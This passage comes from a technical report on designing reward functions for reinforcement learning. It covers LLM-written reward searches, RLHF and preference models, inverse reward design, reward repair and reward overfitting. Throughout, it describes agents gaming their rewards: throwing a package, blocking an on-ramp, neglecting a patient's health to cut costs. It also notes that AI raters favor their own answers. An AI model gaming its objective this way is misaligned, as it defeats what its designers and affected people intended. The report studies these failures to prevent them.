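A task metric may not measure how the robot achieved its result. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead. This counts as success under the task metric, and the statistics on the reward terms did not reveal the problem.

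*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that can interpret video. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, scores video of each trained policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask, and explains what went wrong. The average of these scores, instead of the task metric, determines which reward is kept. In one round, the robot moved the box by leaning on it with its chest. The model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5. It then rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only in proportion to the weaker of the two hand contacts, which meant that pushing with the chest or one hand earned nothing for progress.

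The researchers tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They measured success with the benchmarks' own tests and alignment with a second model, which rated videos on how closely the robot followed the instruction:

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reference reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
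| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The gain on the humanoid tasks is in how the robot behaves rather than how often it succeeds. Most of that gain seems to come from the video analysis. In a test on one task from each group, adding the video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then added only 0.02, though it also raised success from 0.83 to 1.

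The alignment scores call for some caution because GPT-5 judged the policies during the search and GPT-4.1 judged them afterwards, and the two models may make the same mistakes. The low scores of the human rewards on the humanoid tasks are also partly unfair, because the people who designed those rewards had never seen the instructions. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, as the benchmark has none. The comparison with Eureka avoids this problem because Eureka worked from the same instructions.

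### Racing without a task metric

Sony's racing game Gran Turismo is a harder case because good sportsmanship has no agreed formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) argue that Eureka requires a task metric, which may be no easier to design than a reward. Their system started from one sentence asking for an agent that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship.

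In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgments, and the system trained a policy on each. A model then compared every pair of policies, using video and driving data, and a statistical ranking determined the winner. One of the researchers watched the winner, and their description of its faults was added to the instructions for the next round. After four rounds, the researchers trained a policy on the final reward for as long as the policy trained on GT Sophy's reward.

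The researchers repeated the whole search ten times. They counted an agent as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full search, with feedback from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

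GT Sophy's reward took experts a long time to refine, so matching it from one sentence and four rounds of comments is impressive, even on one track with one car. A model was also nearly as good as people at choosing between two drivers. It agreed with experienced players 74 percent of the time, while the players agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. But when a model also supplied the comments, most of the final agents broke the limits, which suggests that picking the better of two policies is easier than noticing what is wrong with both.

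The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 judgments to predict much better than chance and each search collected only ten per round. The system also produced a car that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible, each from a single search, though people judged these behaviors only by watching them.

### Keeping the parts that work

Eureka rewrites the whole reward in each round, so it can lose a useful term along with a bad one. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of reward terms, each with a name, a description and its own code. The model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual terms, and the system builds each new reward as a weighted sum of terms from the pool. If none of the new versions comes close enough to the best earlier result, the system goes back to the previous pool.

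The weights combine the model's assessment with evidence from training. A term gains weight if its value rises and falls with the task metric, allowing for a delay. The system also occasionally tries rarely used terms.

MLREF scored on average 25.2 percent higher than its best rival on seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, and 6.6 percent higher on ten manipulation tasks, using about the same number of training runs per task as its rivals. It had the best result on four of the seven locomotion tasks but only two of the ten manipulation tasks. The manipulation average depends heavily on those two, Lift Underarm and Block Stack. Without Lift Underarm, the lead over Eureka shrinks to about 1 percent, and without both, Eureka is ahead. MLREF may therefore be better at finding rewards that work for tasks on which other searches fail than at improving rewards in general.

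The choice of language model mattered more than any part of the method. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut the average to 41 percent of the full system's, while removing the pool cut it to 73 percent. The Gran Turismo system, which won three times in ten, used GPT-4o to write its rewards, so the same procedure could probably do better with a current model.

### The cost of searching

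All these methods require many training runs. Testing 400 rewards per task is practical for Eureka only because its simulator runs many copies of a robot at once on graphics processors. A GT Sophy agent takes about ten days to train on one such processor and a dozen PlayStations. Michel Ma and colleagues shortened each run to a fifth of that during the search, but training 20 policies at about two days each still takes about 40 days of machine time before the final training.

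Where a fast simulator exists, defenders can reasonably reply that the runs happen in parallel and replace the time of experts, who also train many policies while they adjust a reward by hand. That argument is much weaker for a robot that has to learn in the real world. Designers also can't save much by trying fewer rewards. When Lee and colleagues reduced the number per round from eight to one, success on their two test tasks fell from 1 to 0.20. They suggest having the model criticize its own rewards before any training, which would avoid some wasted runs.

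### Whether a search explains anything

A second objection is that these systems automate trial and error without explaining why a reward works. One of Eureka's printed rewards shows how little the search needs to understand. It subtracts a term labeled as a penalty for spinning an object too fast:

0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty applies only above a speed of 0.5, and it shrinks as the speed rises, from about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5. A designer who read the label would expect the penalty to grow with speed. The term may be harmless, and it might even help in a task about turning objects, but a designer could not tell from a good score whether it helped.

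As noted earlier, there is a reward for every policy. Sorg and colleagues proved in their work on gradient methods that this holds even for an agent whose model of its environment is completely wrong. A reward that produces good behavior may therefore be correcting a fault in the learner and have little to do with the task.

MLREF is meant to measure how much each reward term contributes, but its evidence is only a correlation. A reward for staying upright will rise as a robot learns to walk, even if a different term caused the learning. The Gran Turismo results are more informative because, after the researchers retuned the weights, the generated rewards correlated almost perfectly with the reward whose agent had beaten GT Sophy. Apparently, the language model had found much the same terms every time, and most of the difference came from the weights.

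Still, automated trial and error has an important advantage over human trial and error because anyone can repeat it and count the failures, such as the seven in ten Gran Turismo searches that did not beat GT Sophy. The rewards are also readable code, so a person can find a mislabeled penalty and test what happens without it, even if the search never does.

### Who chooses the measure

The most serious objection is that a search moves the designer's choice from the reward to the task metric or judge. If OpenAI's researchers had used the CoastRunners score as a task metric, a search would have selected whatever reward made the boat earn the most points by circling its lagoon, and a stronger search would have made the problem worse.

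A measure of success is usually easier to choose than a reward. It doesn't have to guide an untrained agent, and it can be slow, rare or impossible to compute at every step. For many of Eureka's tasks, such as turning a cup by 180 degrees, a simple test of success covers nearly everything anyone wants. The designer also has to state the measure before the search begins, which makes it harder to change the goal afterwards.

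This reply is convincing for the cup but not for driving, where Knox and colleagues struggled to define even progress. The reply can also fail for tasks that look simple. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to teach a simulated humanoid to run, once with the task metric and once with a person describing what to correct after each round. They showed videos of both runners to 20 people who did not know which was which. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran more slowly but looked safer and more stable.

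## Inferring the reward from people

The viewers who compared the two running humanoids could say which they preferred without writing a reward. Some researchers conclude that people should not have to write rewards at all. They think people should instead supply evidence of what they want, such as choices between two results, and an algorithm should work out which reward best explains that evidence.

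### From choices to scores

The most common evidence is a pairwise comparison. A rater sees two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The algorithm assumes that each has a hidden score R, and that the chance of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent, a lead of 2 to 88 percent and a lead of 3 to 95 percent.

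The formula also works backwards, from choices to scores. If raters pick A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 88 percent of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's, and B's is about 2 higher than C's. With C set to 0, B scores about 2 and A about 3. The formula then predicts that raters will pick A over C 95 percent of the time. If they do so only 80 percent of the time, and chance does not explain the gap, the formula is wrong for these raters.

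A neural network called the reward model produces the scores. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices more probable under the formula. Suppose the network scores A at 0 and B at 1, and a rater picks A. Under the formula, that choice had a probability of 27 percent, so the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. When both scores reach 0.5, the loss has fallen to 0.69. The trained reward model then supplies the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

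A reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, which makes it useful but unreliable. Pan and colleagues explain that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ passages of ten tokens. Nearly everything a language model writes in training therefore differs from the answers raters compared, and the difference grows as training changes the language model.

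### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward is a human action, so an algorithm can also treat it as evidence of what the person wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind, and that only in those environments does it show what the designer wants.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava. Suppose her reward subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. On her test map, the robot can cross 4 squares of grass and lose 12 points, or go around on 8 squares of dirt and lose 8. It takes the dirt path, as she wanted. But a grass penalty of 2.5 or 30 would have led to the same route, and so would any penalty for lava, since the map has none.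 Her reward is therefore good evidence that the penalty for grass should be more than twice the penalty for dirt, but it provides no evidence about lava, even if her code sets the lava penalty to 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability. If the true reward is w, the chance that the designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × average return under w of a robot that follows the written reward on the test map)

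where β is higher for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. No route on the test map touches lava, so the true value of lava drops out of the calculation. If −10, 0 and +10 per square were equally plausible before Alice wrote her reward, they still are.

This uncertainty matters only if the robot takes it into account when planning. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut across two squares of lava or make a detour that lowers its reward by an extra 3. The average of the three possible values for lava is 0, so a robot that plans with the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst plausible reward. The lava could then lower its reward by 20, so the robot takes the detour.

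The experiments used simulated designers and simulated maps with 5 percent lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and relied on raw measurements of each square. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

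The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The robot's choices also depend on what the designer codes as zero. If the designer codes one of two unfamiliar actions so that its value is 0 under every reward, the robot will choose that action unless the other is better under every plausible reward. Coding the other action as 0 instead can reverse the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point, such as the robot's starting position.

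A more serious problem is that the method assumes the written reward works well, apart from random errors, in the environments the designer had in mind. In the audit of driving rewards, seven of nine ranked a crash above staying parked, which looks more like a shared bias than random error. If a car trained on such a reward crashed often in the designer's own simulator, the method would infer that the designer didn't much mind crashes.

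### Showing the designer where a reward fails

Inverse reward design leaves the designer's omission in place and makes the robot cautious about it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method meant to help the designer fix the omission before deployment. A program keeps a collection of candidate rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. It then looks for the environment where the designer's revised reward is expected to rule out the most candidates. An environment where the car would drive the same way under every candidate would be useless, because the designer's response could not distinguish between them. The designer watches the car in the chosen environment and revises the reward, and the program looks for another environment.

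They tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones, using a reward with six weighted terms. With simulated designers, it improved the reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

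They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The rewards designed with this method produced the fewest violations on average, in seven tests for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. The program also found near misses that passed all seven tests but that experts rated as bad driving, so a search for failed tests alone would not have found them.

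The program can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so the designer won't see lava unless someone has put it in the simulator. The program also has to work out the best behavior for every candidate reward in every environment it considers. With 100 of each, it has to solve 10,000 planning problems per round, which is manageable for a simplified car but not for an agent as slow to train as GT Sophy. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

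### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, combine a written reward with pairwise comparisons. They keep the designer's reward and learn only a correction, g:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few demonstrations. A rater picks the better trajectory in each pair, and the system updates g to fit all the choices so far.

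Suppose the written reward gives a boat 120 for circling and 100 for finishing the race, but the rater prefers finishing. Adding 30 to finishing would correct the order, and so would subtracting 30 from circling. The method favors subtracting because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behavior. Adding would also be risky when the preferred trajectory comes from a mediocre reference policy, since the agent might learn to copy it. The method therefore penalizes changes to the preferred trajectory's score, as well as changes to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. These penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate.

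The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
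| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

Repair matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. After two updates it was far ahead on all but highway traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The final policies also beat the reference policies. A randomly initialized reference policy worked almost as well as a sensible one, but the written reward mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in the tomato task, the method no longer came close to the best possible result.

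The tomato task also shows how learning from scratch can fail. In the comparisons, trajectories that visited more tomatoes were always better, so after 1,800 comparisons the reward model had learned to reward being on a tomato square. But only the first visit waters a tomato, and the agent earned reward by staying on one square. Designers who write rewards by hand make the same mistake of rewarding a means instead of the end.

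These results are good evidence that a flawed but informative reward is worth keeping, but weaker evidence that people could repair it, because a program made all the choices using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry formula. At one minute per comparison, a single round of the pandemic task would take a person 104 hours. Noisier choices hurt performance in the tomato task, at a noise level that reduced a choice's chance of being right from 90 percent to 75 percent. The researchers also tuned the networks' settings on data that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real designer would not have.

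### Whether inference removes intuition or moves it

Inferring the reward spares designers from choosing weights, which they do poorly, but they still have other choices to make. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava work, assumes that someone has supplied the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have written, and the agent's behavior under each.

Someone also has to choose the features. If Alice's robot represents terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and its reward has to be a weighted sum of those amounts, then probably no weights describe what she wants, however much evidence the robot gets.

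Results also depend on which pairs are compared. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues devoted half of the comparisons to pairs from the same policy, early results were worse on the pandemic and tomato tasks, although the pandemic policy eventually outperformed the one from the original method.

AI raters are cheaper than human raters, but Pan and colleagues note that they tend to favor their own answers and are influenced by the order of the options. Human raters pose different problems. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed a system would learn from them.

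The easiest choice to overlook is the model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters compare scores, but not what the scores measure. Most researchers assume that a rater who watches two short clips of behavior prefers the one that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

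regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

where V is the highest return achievable from a state.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and gets −1 for every step. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another two steps away. It collects −2 in both, so a rater who judges by reward collected has no preference. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for moving toward the goal and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for moving away. A rater who judges by regret picks the clip that moves toward the goal 98 percent of the time, as most people probably would.

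### How a wrong model of the rater gives a wrong reward

Suppose raters judge by regret, but the algorithm models them as judging by reward collected. To fit the 98 percent, it must assign two steps toward the goal a total reward 4 higher than two steps away, a difference of 2 per step. It might assign 0 to a step toward the goal and −2 to a step away. These rewards lead to the right route but, like the rewards for correct steps that Knox warns against, they become wrong if somebody moves the goal.

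The algorithm could just as easily learn +2 for a step toward the goal and 0 for a step away, because comparing clips of equal length shows only differences in reward. That reward allows the same endless loop as the bicycle's forward bonus. The true reward, −1 for every step, has neither fault. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this misreading.

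Comparisons can fail to identify a suitable reward even when the model of the rater is right. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. With a prize of 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average, and with a prize of 11 it gains 0.5. A perfectly consistent rater who judges by reward collected ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whichever the prize, so we can't tell from the rankings whether to gamble. A rater who judges by regret ignores luck, and so prefers the gamble even when it loses if the prize is 11, and the safe action even when the gamble wins if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine a reward whose best policies are the right ones, while comparisons by reward collected sometimes don't.

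People recruited online also compared routes in a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than the reward collected did, and the rewards inferred using regret led to better policies. But judging by regret requires a rater to recognize good decisions, which is easier on a grid than in insulin dosing.

### Testing the assumptions

Supporters of inference can reply that this episode counts in their favor. The assumption about raters was a formula, so researchers could test it against a rival and show that it was worse, which they could not do with a designer's feeling that a format bonus should be 0.1.

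A team can also try to make raters fit the model its algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants the true reward of the delivery game, then asked them to compare routes. Displaying the reward collected or the regret for each route moved people's choices toward the displayed measure, although nobody told them to use it. This is impractical in real projects, where the true reward isn't available to the interface. The researchers therefore taught people to calculate one of the two measures themselves, with ten people in each group, and this also moved their choices toward that measure.

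The training did not always carry over to a different game, in this case one about a spaceship. People trained to judge by reward collected still did so more than untrained people, but those trained on regret showed no significant shift. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models and settings but not others.

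Making people's choices fit the model more closely did not guarantee a better reward either. In the original game, training people on regret improved the rewards inferred from their choices. Training them on reward collected also made their choices fit that model better, but the inferred rewards performed comparatively poorly. This may be because such choices often leave the reward undetermined, though the experiment does not establish that.

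The reply is therefore convincing about the model of the rater but less convincing about the features, because raters' choices can fit a formula even if the raters never saw an example of what the features leave out. The researchers in these experiments had also invented the reward and taught it to the participants, so they could check whether the algorithm recovered it. With real raters, a team can check whether choices fit the formula, as in the example of A, B and C, but it has no true reward to compare with the inferred one.

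## Does a reward that works in one setup work in another?

Designers often start with a reward that someone else wrote. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues, 15 had done this for their latest project. The assumption is that a reward that worked with one algorithm, robot or language model will work with another. The same researchers tested this assumption on a small grid, and later work on robots and language models provides evidence for and against it.

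### Reward overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it beats a rival on its training data but loses to it on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards, with learning setups (algorithm, settings and environment) in place of data. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of policies trained on reward r across a set of setups D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a few setups D₁, drawn from a wider range D, if some other reward r₂ exists for which

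M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Suppose the designer's own algorithm scores 80 with reward function r₁ and 60 with r₂, but the average score across four algorithms is 30 with r₁ and 50 with r₂. Then r₁ is overfit to the designer's algorithm.

This matters when other people reuse the reward or, as Knox and colleagues warn, when researchers compare algorithms. It can also mislead a team about its own algorithm. Suppose the team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm, then removes one component and sees performance fall. Performance may have fallen because the component is useful, or because the reward was tuned to suit the complete version. None of this affects a designer who trains one policy, deploys it and never changes anything.

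### The Hungry Thirsty grid

The test environment, called Hungry Thirsty, is a variant of the grid on which Singh and colleagues found that penalizing thirst helps an agent eat. As before, food and water lie in different corners, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent has 200 steps and can move, eat or drink on each. A meal relieves hunger for one step. An agent that isn't thirsty has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is again the number of steps without hunger.

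A reward here is just four numbers, which apply in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The task metric written as a reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and threw out rewards that plainly favored staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from every action in every state. They repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience moves an estimate). A reward's score was the number of fed steps over all 2,000 training attempts, out of a possible 400,000, so it measures both how fast the agent learns and how well it eventually performs.

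How well some rewards worked depended heavily on the settings. In 1,000 further runs per setting, agents given the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 12,600 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8. One possible reason is that an endless run of −1 rewards adds up to −100 at 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they have much farther to move at 0.99.

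### How well the rankings agreed

To see how common this was, the researchers ranked all the rewards in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of all pairs of rewards that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

They also compared four algorithms, using 107 rewards that experts had written for the same task. DDQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of pairs of rewards ranked in the same order, ignoring ties. Random ordering would give 50 percent.

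| Setups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
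| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

So knowing which of two rewards does better in one of these setups barely helps a designer predict which will do better in another. The highest correlation is between PPO and A2C, which are also the two most similar algorithms.

The true agreement is probably somewhat higher than these numbers, because each reward's score comes from only ten runs, and noise in the scores pulls a rank correlation toward zero. Booth and colleagues do not report how well two rankings from the same setup agree, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise. One of their examples suggests that noise matters. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, it averaged about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap is still large but smaller than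 it first appeared, as usually happens when results are picked for being extreme.

All 107 rewards favored the right behavior in easy layouts, because the researchers kept only those that did. Including rewards that fail in every setup would probably have increased the agreement between setups.

### A reward that did carry over

The appendix to the study contains a more encouraging result. For each setting, Booth and colleagues took the reward that had scored best and tested it for 1,000 runs against the winners from other settings. The winner at a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Its average scores elsewhere, rounded, were as follows:

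| Setting changed | This reward | The reward that had won in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8 | 107,000 | 88,000 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 101,000 | 99,000 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | 54,000 | 77,000 |

The reward [-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5] did at least as well at both of the other discount factors as the rewards that won there. It is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and reduced by 0.05. Since every attempt lasts 200 steps, neither change affects which policy is best. When the researchers compared algorithms, the task metric itself came first with both PPO and A2C.

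This is good evidence for stating outcomes first, at least on a task that agents can learn without hints. The exception is the learning rate of 0.25, where the best reward was [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05]. It gives a fed agent 20 times as much reward when it is thirsty as when it isn't. A designer would be unlikely to choose it, and it presumably suits some quirk of learning at such a high rate.

### Thirty experts and one hour

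The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents ranked in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried about four rewards on average. All but one participant added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

Booth and colleagues sorted what participants said aloud into six strategies: folklore, intuition, trial and error, testing a hypothesis, choosing at random and reasoning. Most participants used more than one. One relied on folklore when adjusting the scale of the rewards, because "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". Another reasoned that the scale should be large because the agent would seldom find food. A participant using trial and error gave one state "some arbitrary small value". Half of the participants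 named a specific error at least once before changing their reward.

Many of the final rewards failed to encode the task in at least one layout, a flaw that a better learning algorithm would not have fixed. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it fed the agent as well as the best policy under the task metric. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 passed and 16 (53 percent) failed.

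To measure overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a final reward as overfit if one of the participant's discarded rewards beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps (four per attempt) with any of the three algorithms. By this count, 15 of 22 participants overfit. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031.

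This test counts overfitting leniently, because a discarded reward has to beat the submitted one under only one of the three algorithms. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues instead compare averages over the three algorithms, and the count falls to 11 of 24. Both versions show that a discarded reward did better elsewhere, but neither shows that the submitted one did better in the participant's own setup, which the definition also requires. Some participants may have picked a bad reward under the one-hour time limit rather than overfitted.

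### Why one participant's agent never eats

The most common mistake was to score how good each state is and forget that rewards add up. In the study, 83 percent of participants reasoned this way at some point, while only 30 percent mentioned accumulation. Participant 25, for example, thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but fed, and −1 to being both hungry and thirsty.

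Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reward ranks single moments reasonably. The sums below are this report's own estimate of why, and they leave out discounting.

An agent that stays at the water is always hungry. On average, it spends ten steps not thirsty for every step it spends thirsty, so it earns

(10 × 0.3 − 1) / 11 = 0.18 per step

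The alternative is to go back and forth. In the worst layout of the four-by-four grid, food and water are nine steps apart. A visit to the food gives ten fed steps on average, nine at a reward of 1 and a last one at −0.35, when thirst sets in. The walk to the water then costs nine steps at −1. Drinking and walking back takes ten steps at 0.3. The whole round earns

(9 − 0.35 − 9 + 3) / 29 = 0.09 per step

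That is half of what the agent gets for never eating, and it is too high because it holds only if the agent never becomes thirsty on the way back to the food. The chance of nine steps without thirst is only 39 percent. If the agent turns around for another drink whenever it becomes thirsty, going back and forth earns about −0.08 per step.

When food and water are three steps apart, the same calculation, including the extra drinks, gives about 0.32 per step, so eating beats staying at the water. The reward can therefore appear to work in a test with a favorable layout and fail when somebody moves the food.

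Participant 23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this participant's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], has this fault and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

### How far the study generalizes

The study covers one very small environment. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, including seven undergraduates, and the study counted anyone who had taken a single course in reinforcement learning as an expert. Engineers with months to spend and a working simulator might do better, or they might do worse because a real reward has more than four numbers to set.

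Booth and colleagues point out another limit: Hungry Thirsty has a task metric that everybody accepts. Their method can't detect overfitting in tasks where nobody can state the metric. Muslimani and colleagues later used a modified version of the same grid with 11 practitioners, but they were testing a tool for choosing between rewards, so their study doesn't extend the overfitting result to a larger environment.

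The paper advises defining the reward twice. One version states the problem and stays fixed. The other helps a particular algorithm learn, and the designer should expect to retune it along with the algorithm's other settings. This is close to Knox's recommendation to keep hints in a separate function. The advice also applies to automatic searches that choose a reward first and tune everything else afterwards, since changing the other settings may change which reward is best.

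### Walking robots

The clearest example outside a grid is a simulated humanoid robot in *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). A walking reward that designers had tuned for PPO produced a natural gait with PPO, but with a faster algorithm it produced abrupt arm movements, and the team judged the gait unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed the gait. But when the team trained PPO on the new reward, the robot learned slowly and then walked too slowly to be useful.

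Each reward worked better with its own algorithm than with the other, which matches the definition of overfitting. The evidence comes from comparing gaits by eye on one robot, so it shows that the effect occurs but not how often. The team also notes that the return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice, so a designer who looked only at the training curve could have missed the problem.

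Seven months later, much the same team reported a contrasting result in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). They trained two different humanoids with three algorithms on nearly the same reward. It had fewer than ten terms, while rewards for such robots often have more than 20. The main terms reward following a commanded speed and direction, and others cover foot height, posture and smooth movement. The trained policies also worked on the physical robots.

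Short rewards may transfer better between setups because they contain less that could fit one algorithm, but the team did not run a long reward in the same setups for comparison. It also tuned the algorithms' settings carefully, so some of the fitting may have happened there instead of in the reward. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay on its feet, which adapts the reward to each learner's progress. PPO also took longer than the other two algorithms and struggled when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds.

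*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) holds more things constant, with 65 training runs per algorithm on one humanoid, all using the same settings and the same reward for imitating recorded movements. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080, although the robots stayed up for about equally long. The algorithm clearly matters, but because only one reward was tested, we can't tell whether another algorithm would have come out ahead with a different one.

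If a reward's success depends on the algorithm, one answer is to build an algorithm that is less sensitive to the choice of reward. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) takes this approach with HEPO, which got better results than PPO from the expert-written rewards of a standard robotics benchmark. In the same work, people without expertise wrote rewards for simulated robots, and PPO often failed with them. Such failures may be due partly to the reward and partly to the algorithm.

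### A searched reward on a new task

Changing the task is a harder test than changing the algorithm. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards on two grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes, then tested the best ones on a third puzzle not used in the search. Each candidate reward consisted of 12 numbers, which set how much the agent received for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, and opening or closing something. Metoyer published the tests and the criteria for success before running the search, which is rare in this field.

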